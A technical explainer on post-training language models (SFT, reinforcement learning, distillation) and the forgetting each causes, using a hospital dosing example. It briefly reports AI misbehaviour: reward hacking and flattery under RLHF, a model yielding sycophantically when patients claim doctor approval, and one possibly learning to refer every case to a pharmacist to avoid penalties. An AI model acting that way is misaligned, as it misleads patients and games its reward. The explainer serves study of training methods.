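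The team tested the law on a network small enough to train hundreds of times. Given an image of a handwritten digit, the network had to name any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct answers for a 4. The team also measured how much the network lost of its earlier ability to recognise pictures of clothing. A single curve linked KL divergence to this forgetting for both SFT and reinforcement learning (R² = 0.96). Measures of how far the weights had moved predicted forgetting much less accurately (R² between 0.34 and 0.58). In the language models, the fit with KL divergence was looser (R² = 0.71).

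The dosing example shows why the two methods might move a model by different distances. Suppose the model gives the correct dose as "300 mg" with probability 0.15 and as "0.3 g" with probability 0.05. Reinforcement learning that rewards both answers would ideally raise these probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, keeping their ratio. The KL divergence from the original model, measured in the direction of the usual RL penalty, is then 1.61. It is 1.90 after SFT that always uses "300 mg" and 3.00 after SFT that always uses "0.3 g", although all three models are equally accurate. *RL's Razor* proves that, with a pass-or-fail reward, policy gradients converge to the fully accurate model closest to the original, but the proof relies on assumptions that neural networks do not generally meet.

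If forgetting depends on how far training moves a model from its original outputs, SFT on ideally chosen answers should cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning. In the digit task, the team could calculate the always-correct labels closest to the network's original predictions, and SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. No one can calculate such labels for long written answers, so developers can only approximate them, for example by training on answers to which the model already assigns high probability.

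Later tests of the law have given mixed results. Across Chen and colleagues' two smallest models, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52. Some of their results for Qwen-2.5-1.5B fit the law poorly. SFT on the model's own answers to general-knowledge questions produced a KL divergence of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points on other tasks, while GRPO on arithmetic puzzles produced a divergence of 34.9 and a loss of 0.9 points. The two tasks may not be comparable, because KL divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer. But even within general knowledge, SFT on a larger model's answers produced three times the divergence of SFT on the model's own answers (9.2 against 3.0) and a slightly smaller loss.

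On one dataset, *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between how far a model had moved and how much it forgot. On the biomedical questions of BioASQ, models that had moved further tended to lose less of their instruction-following ability. Each correlation rests on only six points, which is too few to refute the law, but the results do weaken the case for it in medicine.

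In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) studied a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions. They identified the attention heads (the units that make up the attention layers) the original model relied on for the task. The model still used about 52 per cent of these heads after SFT and about 68 per cent after reinforcement learning. The model trained by reinforcement learning also retained more of its other abilities, even though its KL divergence from the original was larger.

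That result contradicts the law less than it seems to, because the team measured KL divergence on the old tasks, whereas the law concerns the new one. They also ran reinforcement learning on top of the SFT model, so they compared SFT alone with SFT followed by RLVR. The result does raise the possibility that a later RLVR stage can restore some of what SFT disrupted. For now, a large KL divergence on the new task is a reason to check a model more carefully, but a small one does not guarantee that the model has kept its abilities.

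### Forward and reverse KL

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning to the direction of a KL divergence between the model $\pi$ and an ideal policy $\pi^*$, instead of the starting model. SFT minimises the forward divergence, $\text{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$, which penalises the model for giving low probability to any answer in the training data. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse divergence, $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which penalises the model for producing answers that the ideal policy would rarely give.

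Chen and colleagues simulated forgetting with an ideal policy that has two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. A model with a single peak had to move it to learn the task, and lost slightly more of the old peak under reverse KL than under forward KL (0.70 against 0.64, where 1 is total loss). One might expect this result, since reverse KL allows a model to settle on one kind of good answer and ignore the rest.

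The result changed in the second simulation, where the model itself had two peaks. Training with forward KL lost 0.12 of the old peak, while training with reverse KL moved the spare peak onto the new task and left the old one almost intact. This simulation is probably closer to reality, because a large language model has many kinds of behaviour. But reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

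Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned the picture into a theory. Let $\beta$ now stand for the share of the model's probability on the old peak. If the two peaks don't overlap and SFT uses only new data, its loss is

$$\log\frac{1}{1-\beta} + \text{a term that does not depend on } \beta$$

The first term is 1.39 when the old share is 0.75, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and zero when the old share is zero. SFT can therefore always lower its loss by shrinking the old peak, even if the model already represents both peaks perfectly. Reverse KL is lowest when the old share equals its value in the ideal policy.

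However, the comparison favours reinforcement learning because its ideal policy already includes the old behaviour, which is missing from the SFT data. If old examples made up 20 per cent of those data, the optimal SFT model would also assign 20 per cent of its probability to the old behaviour. The theory therefore supports replay, which mixes old examples into the training data, as much as it supports reinforcement learning. It also assumes that old and new behaviour compete for the same probability. In practice, a request to translate French and a question about warfarin are different prompts, and learning one affects the other only through shared weights.

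Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, study one way shared weights can cause harm. They ask whether SFT can make a model forget even if every training answer is correct, simply because the teacher uses certain wordings more often than others. In their simple classification model, an answer's score is split into a part for meaning and a part for wording. Reinforcement learning rewards all correct wordings alike, so a model that starts out equally likely to use each of them stays that way, while SFT trains it to copy the teacher's most frequent wordings.

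Suppose a hospital's training cases are all discharge letters. The teacher always writes "contraindicated" when a drug is unsafe but uses a dozen different phrases when it is safe. SFT then links "contraindicated" strongly to discharge letters but spreads the support for safe answers thinly over many phrases. Because the model gives the highest-scoring wording, it may write "contraindicated" in a letter about a safe drug. Liang and colleagues prove that, under conditions like these, SFT introduces errors on both the old and new tasks for at least a limited period of training, whereas reinforcement learning introduces none.

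The proof covers a linear model that starts out perfect, and it was checked in simulations, not on a language model. Still, it suggests an easy precaution of varying the wording of the training answers equally for every conclusion.

### Which abilities suffer most

Joshi and colleagues found that models' scores fell far more on tests that require a written answer than on multiple-choice tests. At the highest learning rate, scores for instruction-following, programming, mathematics and safety fell by an average of 20 to 49 points, depending on the task and method. Scores for general knowledge, common sense and factual accuracy, all tested by multiple choice, fell by 3 to 8 points. The models may still have the knowledge but no longer produce answers in a usable form. A hospital that tests a corrected model only with multiple-choice exams would miss most of the loss.

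Averages can also hide serious losses in individual capabilities. In the chemistry experiment, the carefully tuned SFT model lost 1.4 points on average, but its instruction-following fell by 9.0 points while its programming improved by 5.8. SDFT lost 15.6 points of instruction-following on the same task. After training on the bar exam, both methods lost about 23 points of instruction-following. SFT also lost 19 points in mathematics, compared with 2 for SDFT. Resistance to jailbreaks fell by about half with both methods.

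*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they were built from. Sixteen were popular public models for mathematics or programming, and the team trained the other three to estimate the nutrients in a meal. General abilities fell by an average of 33.2 points.

| Fine-tuned for | Ability | Parent | After SFT |
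|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Following precise instructions | 71.3% | 52.7% |
| Programming | Following precise instructions | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| Programming | Answering questions about a passage | 95.9% | 62.2% |
| Nutrition | Replying in the user's language | 77.3% | 1.9% |
| Nutrition | Recognising that a message is not about food | 98.8% | 22.6% |

A nutrition model replies to the message "Hello, world!" with an amount of carbohydrate. Its training examples were all English descriptions of meals, so training never required it to distinguish meal descriptions from other messages or to choose a language. A hospital's dosing model could fail the same way if every training prompt asks for a dose. These figures don't show how much of the lost capability gentler training settings would have preserved.

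Tang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no further training. The fine-tuned model answers first, and the model it was fine-tuned from then takes that answer as input and generates the final reply. This preserved an average of 92 per cent of the gains from fine-tuning and recovered 94 per cent of the lost general abilities, though the developer has to run two models for each question.

General tests may also miss the loss of abilities within the field. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) finds that methods for reducing general forgetting do not preserve a model's ability to follow instructions about translation. Several of these methods limit how much the model's behaviour changes on the training prompts, but not on other kinds of prompt. A dosing model might similarly lose the ability to show its calculation on request, or to give the dose in millilitres of syrup.

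### Less variety in the answers

A model can start giving a narrower range of answers to the same prompt while keeping its scores, because few tests measure that range. Kirk and colleagues compared SFT and RLHF on summarisation and instruction following in 2023, and found that RLHF generalised better than SFT to new kinds of prompt but produced substantially less varied answers.

Under the RL objective, even a slight preference can have this effect. Suppose a model suggests each of three sound treatment plans a third of the time, and raters prefer one of them to either of the others in 55 per cent of comparisons. The reward model then scores that plan 0.2 points higher. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the policy that maximises the objective exactly gives that plan 79 per cent of the time and the others about 11 per cent each. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that TTT-Discover, a recent method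 related to reinforcement learning, can lose a lower-scoring peak completely if its KL penalty is too weak.

RLVR should be less prone to this, because a checker that accepts all three plans gives them the same reward. In practice it has also narrowed the range of answers. Cheng and colleagues found fewer strategies per question after RLVR, and Yue and colleagues found that the original models solved more problems than the trained ones when both had many attempts. The loss hardly matters for a dose with one right value, but it matters more when a doctor asks for several possible diagnoses or a developer plans to sample many answers and pick the best. Developers can check for it by counting the distinct correct answers in, say, 20 replies to the same prompt before and after training.

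### Choosing settings by gain and retention

Joshi and colleagues recommend choosing the setting with the largest target gain minus non-target drop. A setting that gains 36.8 points and loses 8.5 scores 28.3, so it ranks below one that gains 34.6 and loses 1.4, which scores 33.2. Weighting gains and losses equally is only a convention. A developer can instead set a maximum acceptable loss, such as 2 points, and choose the setting with the highest gain within that limit.

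Either rule requires testing old abilities at every setting. Joshi and colleagues looked for an easier warning sign in the training loss and in how far the weights had moved, but neither distinguished runs that caused heavy forgetting from runs that did not. They found that most of the nine abilities rose and fell together across settings, so it is possible to test fewer of them.

In the chemistry experiment, 23 of the 84 ways to pick three abilities from the nine led to the same choice of setting as the full set for both SFT and SDFT. The combination chosen from these 23 was general knowledge (the MMLU test), mathematics (MATH) and the refusal of harmful requests (WildGuardTest). These three tests also led to the same settings as all nine on tool use and the bar exam. Any of the other 22 combinations would have lowered gain minus drop by less than 1.4 points.

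The shortcut is only for choosing a setting. It doesn't test instruction-following, the ability that fell most in the chemistry experiment, so a developer should measure the damage by running the full set of tests on the chosen model, along with tests of any field-specific skills its staff rely on.

Joshi and colleagues also reduced the number of training runs. Their search for SFT works as follows:

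1. Start with the smallest batch size and a learning rate in the middle of the range.
2. If the average drop is more than 2 points, try a lower learning rate. Otherwise, try a higher one. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time.
3. Take the run with the best gain minus drop, and try the next larger batch size at the same learning rate. If that is no better, stop.

This took four runs per task instead of 21. It found the best setting for chemistry and tool use, but its setting for the bar exam was 2.7 points worse than the best. A hospital could tune SFT this way, then give SDFT or GRPO the same number of runs before choosing a method. It should choose the settings on one set of questions and report the results on another. Joshi and colleagues did this for every task except tool use, which had only 97 questions, too few to divide.

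## Combining the stages

Most developers who correct a model use more than one kind of training. They usually run SFT before reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model already gives occasionally. If SFT raises the probability of the right dose from 0.001 to 0.10, the chance that at least one in a group of eight samples has it rises from under 1 per cent to 57 per cent.

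Running SFT before RLVR can make a very large difference. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, trained Llama 3.2-3B, which initially scored 2.1 per cent on their mathematics tests. RLVR alone raised the score to 3.0 per cent. SFT alone, on about 889,000 solutions from a stronger model, raised it to 67.7 per cent, and adding RLVR after SFT raised it to 70.4 per cent.

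Some models need little or no SFT before reinforcement learning. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained two models to write formal descriptions of business processes. Llama needed SFT first. Qwen could already produce nearly the right format, and it reached the study's highest score for correct syntax (0.928) without SFT.

### How much SFT to do first

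The best SFT model may not be the best starting point for reinforcement learning. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics by training hundreds of models with SFT and then RLVR. In one set of Llama models, the score after SFT explained only 43 per cent of the variation in the final score.

Two SFT practices explain many of the mismatches between SFT scores and results after RLVR. Repeating the same examples kept raising the SFT score, but a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on its data eight times performed worse after RLVR than one trained on it twice. Training on the shortest solutions also raised the SFT score quickly but left less room for later improvement. With Qwen3-4B, more SFT lowered the final score.

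Kang and colleagues found a better predictor in pass@64, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 64 attempts. If a model solves a problem in $c$ of $n$ samples, the estimate for $k$ attempts is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

A problem solved in 3 of 256 samples adds 0.58 to the count for pass@64 but only 0.01 to the count for a single attempt. Pass@64 therefore gives more weight to rare correct answers, which reinforcement learning needs. When the team varied the number of training examples and passes, the rank correlation with the final score was 0.95 on Llama and 0.92 on Mistral for pass@64, compared with 0.75 and 0.78 for single-attempt accuracy.

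*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of the SFT loss on logic puzzles, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base. One version trained only on tokens to which the model already assigned fairly high probability. It scored best after SFT but worst after each model went through the same reinforcement learning.

They blame a mismatch between the examples and what the model writes for itself. Suppose that after a certain opening, the teacher gives the next two steps probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, while the model gives them 0.1 and 0.2. SFT teaches the model the opening, but during reinforcement learning the model rarely continues as the teacher did. Their remedy, PEAR, weights each token's loss by the model's probability of writing the rest of the example, divided by the teacher's. The opening here would get a weight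 of (0.1 × 0.2)/(0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.03. After reinforcement learning, the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 38.3 per cent of the puzzles with PEAR and 13.1 per cent with ordinary SFT.

Stopping SFT before the loss on held-out examples levels off can lower the scores that RLVR later reaches. Ding and colleagues tracked this loss and started RLVR at different points. On Qwen2.5-7B, starting before the loss levelled off gave an estimated ceiling of 80.7 points, and starting on the plateau gave 84.0. These ceilings are extrapolations to unlimited reinforcement learning, but measured scores on Llama 3.2-3B agree, with 65.5 at best from an early start and 70.4 from the plateau. Only severe overfitting, with the held-out loss more than 10 per cent above its minimum, caused a rapid decline. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026),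 incorrectly cites this work as showing that early SFT checkpoints are better starting points.

Some evidence favours starting reinforcement learning from an early SFT checkpoint. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) used one to five passes of SFT to train agents to navigate screens, and the agent with one pass earned the highest reward after reinforcement learning, despite a poor start. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found a later optimum. The benefit of reinforcement learning jumped at about 2,000 SFT steps, peaked at around 3,000 and was still high at 4,000.

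These results conflict less than they appear to, because "early" means different things for different datasets. The held-out loss may level off after one pass through a large, repetitive dataset, but Ding and colleagues needed ten times the compute of their early checkpoint. The held-out loss is a better guide than the number of passes, and Kang and colleagues also found it predicted the final score well. A hospital could save a checkpoint after each pass, discard those whose held-out loss has clearly risen, and start reinforcement learning from the one with the highest pass@64.

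Test scores after SFT may not show how a model will respond to reinforcement learning. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compared agents that had similar test scores after two kinds of SFT, and they developed differently under the same GRPO training. If the budget allows, it is safer to try reinforcement learning from two checkpoints.

### Bugs in the SFT baselines

Several teams have proposed mixing SFT and reinforcement learning in a single stage and reported better results than running them in sequence. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced many of these gains to faulty baselines.

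The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, developers split each batch into smaller pieces and add up the gradients. In one memory-saving mode, DeepSpeed used only the gradients of the first piece and silently dropped the rest. The second bug was in OpenRLHF, which averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged those averages. If one piece has 10 answer tokens and another has 990, each token in the short piece counts 99 times as much as one in the long piece.

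The DeepSpeed bug weakened the SFT runs but not the mixed methods, which ran on software that does not use DeepSpeed. The averaging bug also affected some of the mixed methods, so the team fixed it in the two it reran. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fixing only the averaging bug raised the SFT score from 48.3 to 49.1, fixing only the DeepSpeed bug raised it to 53.4, and fixing both raised it to 54.0. SFT run in a separate program scored 53.8.

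After these corrections, SFT followed by RLVR averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, against 53.2 for SRFT, the best of five mixed methods. SRFT's developers had also weakened their SFT baseline by using a learning rate ten times lower and other unfavourable settings. On Llama-3.1-8B, SFT followed by RLVR scored 43.7, and the best mixed method scored 21.5. Llama had little mathematical training, so the mixed methods began with almost no reward, whereas after SFT the model started reinforcement learning with about 60 per cent of the maximum reward.

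The correction also changes the estimate of how much reinforcement learning a developer needs. With 50 steps instead of 500, the Qwen model scored 55.6, and the whole sequence took just over half the compute of LUFFY. Of the two mixed methods whose compute the team estimated, LUFFY needed less.

Mixed training may still be useful, since SRFT kept a lead outside mathematics (62.5 against 59.9) and nobody in this comparison tried a mixed stage after a sound SFT stage. The DeepSpeed bug dates from September 2024 and also affected other popular training programs, so it could have weakened the SFT results in comparisons with DPO or ordinary RLVR too. A developer who gets a surprisingly poor SFT result should repeat the run in a different training program before starting reinforcement learning.

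Some developers add DPO between SFT and RLVR to strengthen particular behaviours, such as following precise instructions. Kang and colleagues describe this stage as optional, and an extra stage may add very little, as the tiny gains in StatLLaMA show.

### Retraining on the model's own correct answers

The simplest method between SFT and reinforcement learning is rejection sampling, in which the model supplies its own training examples. For the hospital, it would work like this:

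1. The model writes eight answers to each training case.
2. A script or a pharmacist discards the wrong ones.
3. The hospital keeps at most two or three answers per case.
4. SFT trains the model on what is left, and the new model starts again at step 1.

Without the limit in step 3, easy cases would dominate the training data. If the model answers each case eight times, a case it gets right 90 per cent of the time yields about seven usable answers on average, while one it gets right 5 per cent of the time yields 0.4. For cases it always gets wrong, which yield none, Yu and colleagues describe methods in which the model sees the reference answer and writes its own version, which is added to the training data if it is correct. They also cite evidence that checking only the final answer is not enough, and that selecting for relevant, coherent reasoning steps improves the result.

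Each round needs fresh answers, because SFT on answers saved from the starting model caused heavy forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that Qwen3-32B became worse at following instructions even after SFT on its own unfiltered answers, which contained nothing new for it to learn.

This likely happens because any finite batch differs slightly from the model's usual output. Training on the batch shifts the model a little, so the saved answers no longer quite match what it would produce, and the error builds up.

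### On-policy distillation

Rejection sampling gives one verdict on a whole answer. On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token, using a stronger model as the teacher. The student writes an answer, and the teacher reads it and calculates how probable it would have found each token. The reward for token $y_t$ is

$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

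In the dosing example, suppose the teacher gives 300 mg a probability of 0.95 and 500 mg a probability of 0.02, while the student gives them 0.20 and 0.60. The student's reward is log(0.02/0.60), or −3.4, for writing 500 mg and log(0.95/0.20), or +1.6, for writing 300 mg. Averaged over the student's answers, the reward equals the negative of the reverse KL divergence from the teacher, so it is highest when the two models' probabilities match.

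The feedback can show where an answer went wrong. In an example from Thinking Machines, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher penalised the phrases that began this line of reasoning, but not the wrong final number, which was predictable from the earlier reasoning.

As a result, training takes much less compute than with a single reward per answer. In figures from the Qwen team that Thinking Machines quotes, a small model scored 55.0 per cent on a mathematics competition after SFT. RLVR raised this to 67.6 per cent in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 per cent in 1,800, excluding the compute used to train the teacher. In its own experiment, Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation to raise a model from 60 to 70 per cent on the same test, with roughly a ninth to a thirtieth of the compute it extrapolated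 that further SFT would need.

A second experiment is closer to a hospital's problem. The company wanted Qwen3-8B to learn its internal documents without losing the ability to follow instructions. It first trained the model on documents, alone or mixed with ordinary conversations. It then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, on general prompts unrelated to the documents.

| Model | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
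|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After 70% documents, 30% conversations | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation restored most of the lost ability, and the model kept what it had learned. A hospital that has already damaged a model with SFT could try the same repair, which needs only the pre-SFT model and a set of general prompts.

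To correct a medical error, however, the hospital needs a teacher that gets the answer right, and the student will copy the teacher's mistakes. The method can also be unstable. *Stabilizing On-Policy Distillation for MLLM Reasoning with Global Normalization* (2026) reports that raw token rewards can make the gradients explode and that normalising the rewards within each batch prevents this.

### Self-distillation from examples

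SDFT removes the need for a stronger teacher. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the model as its own teacher by showing one copy the correct example. For a question $x$ and an example answer $c$, the objective is to minimise

$$\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

The first distribution is the student, which has only the question. The second is the teacher. Each training step has four parts:

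1. The student answers the question.
2. The teacher receives the question and a pharmacist's answer, with an instruction to give a response of its own.
3. The teacher calculates its probabilities for each next token of the student's answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them.
4. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's, so that it improves too.

The implicit reward for an answer is how much more probable it becomes when the model is given the example. Although the theory uses the reverse KL divergence, Shenfeld and colleagues got the best results with the forward KL at each token. The method is still on-policy, because the student generates the answers.

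SDFT works only if the example makes the model a good teacher. On a test of software tools, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42 per cent of the tasks without the matching example and all of them with it. The teacher was also closer to the original model than a model trained by SFT was (a KL divergence of 0.68 against 1.26).

Shenfeld and colleagues then trained one model on chemistry questions, software tools and clinical reasoning in turn. With SDFT, the model learned each skill and kept the earlier ones, whereas SFT performance on each skill fell quickly once training moved on to the next. Joshi and colleagues later found that well-tuned SFT could match SDFT on chemistry and tools, but they trained on one task at a time. SDFT's advantage in learning a sequence of skills has therefore not been tested against better-tuned SFT.

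SDFT also helped with new facts. The team trained the model on questions about natural disasters from 2025, which it could not have known about. Some test questions were indirect, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, so the model had to use a fact instead of just repeating it.

| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
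| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| No training, correct article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

Looking up the article was still slightly better than any kind of training, although a real search would not always find the right one.

The medical result matters most for a hospital whose records contain answers but no reasoning. SFT on such answers lowered the accuracy of Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, on clinical questions from 31.2 to 23.5 per cent and made its replies much shorter. SDFT on the same data raised accuracy to 43.7 per cent and preserved most of the replies' length.

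SDFT took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long, because the student has to write answers during training. Its advantage over SFT also depends on the size of the model. On chemistry, SDFT was worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, 4 points better with 7 billion and 7 points better with 14 billion. The student sometimes picks up phrases such as "Based on the text", even though it hasn't been given a text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly prevents this. Shenfeld and colleagues also had difficulty using SDFT to turn an ordinary model into one that writes out its reasoning, so SFT remains the better choice for that.

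### What each method costs

In the table, "M" marks a figure or failure from actual training runs. The other entries are inferences from how the method works or from incidents without a controlled test.

| Method | What the developer supplies | Compute | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Example answers | 1 | Loss of other abilities (M) |
| DPO | Pairs of better and worse answers | 2 to 4 times SFT (M) | The better answer becomes less likely too (M) |
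| RLHF | Human comparisons and further prompts | About 12 times SFT (M) | Flattery and other reward hacking |
| RLVR | Prompts and an automatic check | About 60 times SFT (M) | No learning where every sample fails (M) |
| Rejection sampling | Prompts and a check | SFT plus the cost of sampling | Saved answers cause forgetting (M); hard cases drop out |
| On-policy distillation | Prompts and a stronger model | About a tenth of RLVR (M) | The student copies the teacher's errors |
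| SDFT | Example answers | 2.5 times SFT (M) | Small models are poor teachers (M) |

The compute figures come from different models and tasks, so they give only rough orders of magnitude. The DPO figure is the running time in Savage and colleagues' clinical study. The RLHF figure covers only the reinforcement learning stage of InstructGPT, without the reward model. The RLVR figure comes from Mytsyk and colleagues' work on flattery. Their model wrote 64 replies to each question, and a run with eight would use less compute. None of the figures includes the time of the people who write or check answers, which for a small medical dataset could easily cost more than the computing.

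### Repairing a drug-interaction error

Suppose a hospital's model keeps telling patients who take simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, that they can also take the antibiotic clarithromycin. Clarithromycin slows the breakdown of simvastatin and can lead to severe muscle damage, so patients should not take the two together.

The hospital first writes 40 differently worded cases that combine clarithromycin with simvastatin, and 40 more in which the antibiotic is amoxicillin, which is safe with simvastatin. The model answers each case 64 times and ends every reply with "avoid", "safe" or "ask a pharmacist", so a script can check it. Suppose the right answer never appears in 16 of the clarithromycin cases, appears occasionally in 20, and appears most of the time in 4.

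**The right answer never appears in 64 samples.** The model's true rate of right answers could still be up to about 4.6 per cent, so the hospital draws a few hundred more samples for each of these 16 cases. If the right answer still doesn't appear, the hospital adds a page from a drug reference to the prompt.

- If the model now gets the case right, it lacked the fact or could not recall it. The hospital can keep supplying the page, which needs no training. If it wants the knowledge in the weights, it can use SDFT with a pharmacist's answers as the examples.
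- If the model is still wrong with the page in front of it, the fault is in its inference. It needs more data in the form of worked examples, which name the enzyme involved, state what the antibiotic does to it and draw the conclusion. SFT on these should continue until the held-out loss levels off.

The hospital then samples the cases again. Once the right answer appears in about one reply in ten, they can join the next group.

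If the model occasionally gives the right answer, the hospital starts with rejection sampling, because a script can check the verdict. It keeps up to three correct replies per case and includes the amoxicillin cases. If accuracy stops improving after two or three rounds, the hospital moves to RLVR. When errors are dangerous, a suitable reward is +1 for the right verdict, 0 for "ask a pharmacist" and −1 for a wrong verdict. But if the model is still wrong more than half the time, it could learn to refer every patient to the pharmacist. The hospital should raise accuracy before using this reward, or start with a smaller penalty.

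Preference pairs are more useful for qualities the script cannot check, such as whether a patient would understand the warning. A pharmacist picks the better of two replies sampled from the model, and DPO trains the model on those pairs. The replies should differ clearly, and the hospital should log the probability of the preferred one to check that it doesn't fall. Full RLHF would make little sense for one error, because the hospital has only 80 prompts, while OpenAI used 33,000 to train InstructGPT's reward model.

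**If the right answer appears most of the time**, the hospital looks at what the failures have in common. If the model gives in when patients write that their doctor has already approved the antibiotic, the fault is sycophancy. SFT can train the model to give the same answer it gives without that claim. The training examples should also include cases where the patient supplies good evidence and the model should change its answer.

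Whichever branch it follows, the hospital tests the result on pairs that were not in training, such as simvastatin and the antifungal itraconazole, which are also unsafe together. It also repeats its tests of instruction-following and other general abilities. If the model now warns patients about amoxicillin, it has learned to warn about antibiotics in general, and it needs more safe cases before another stage of training.
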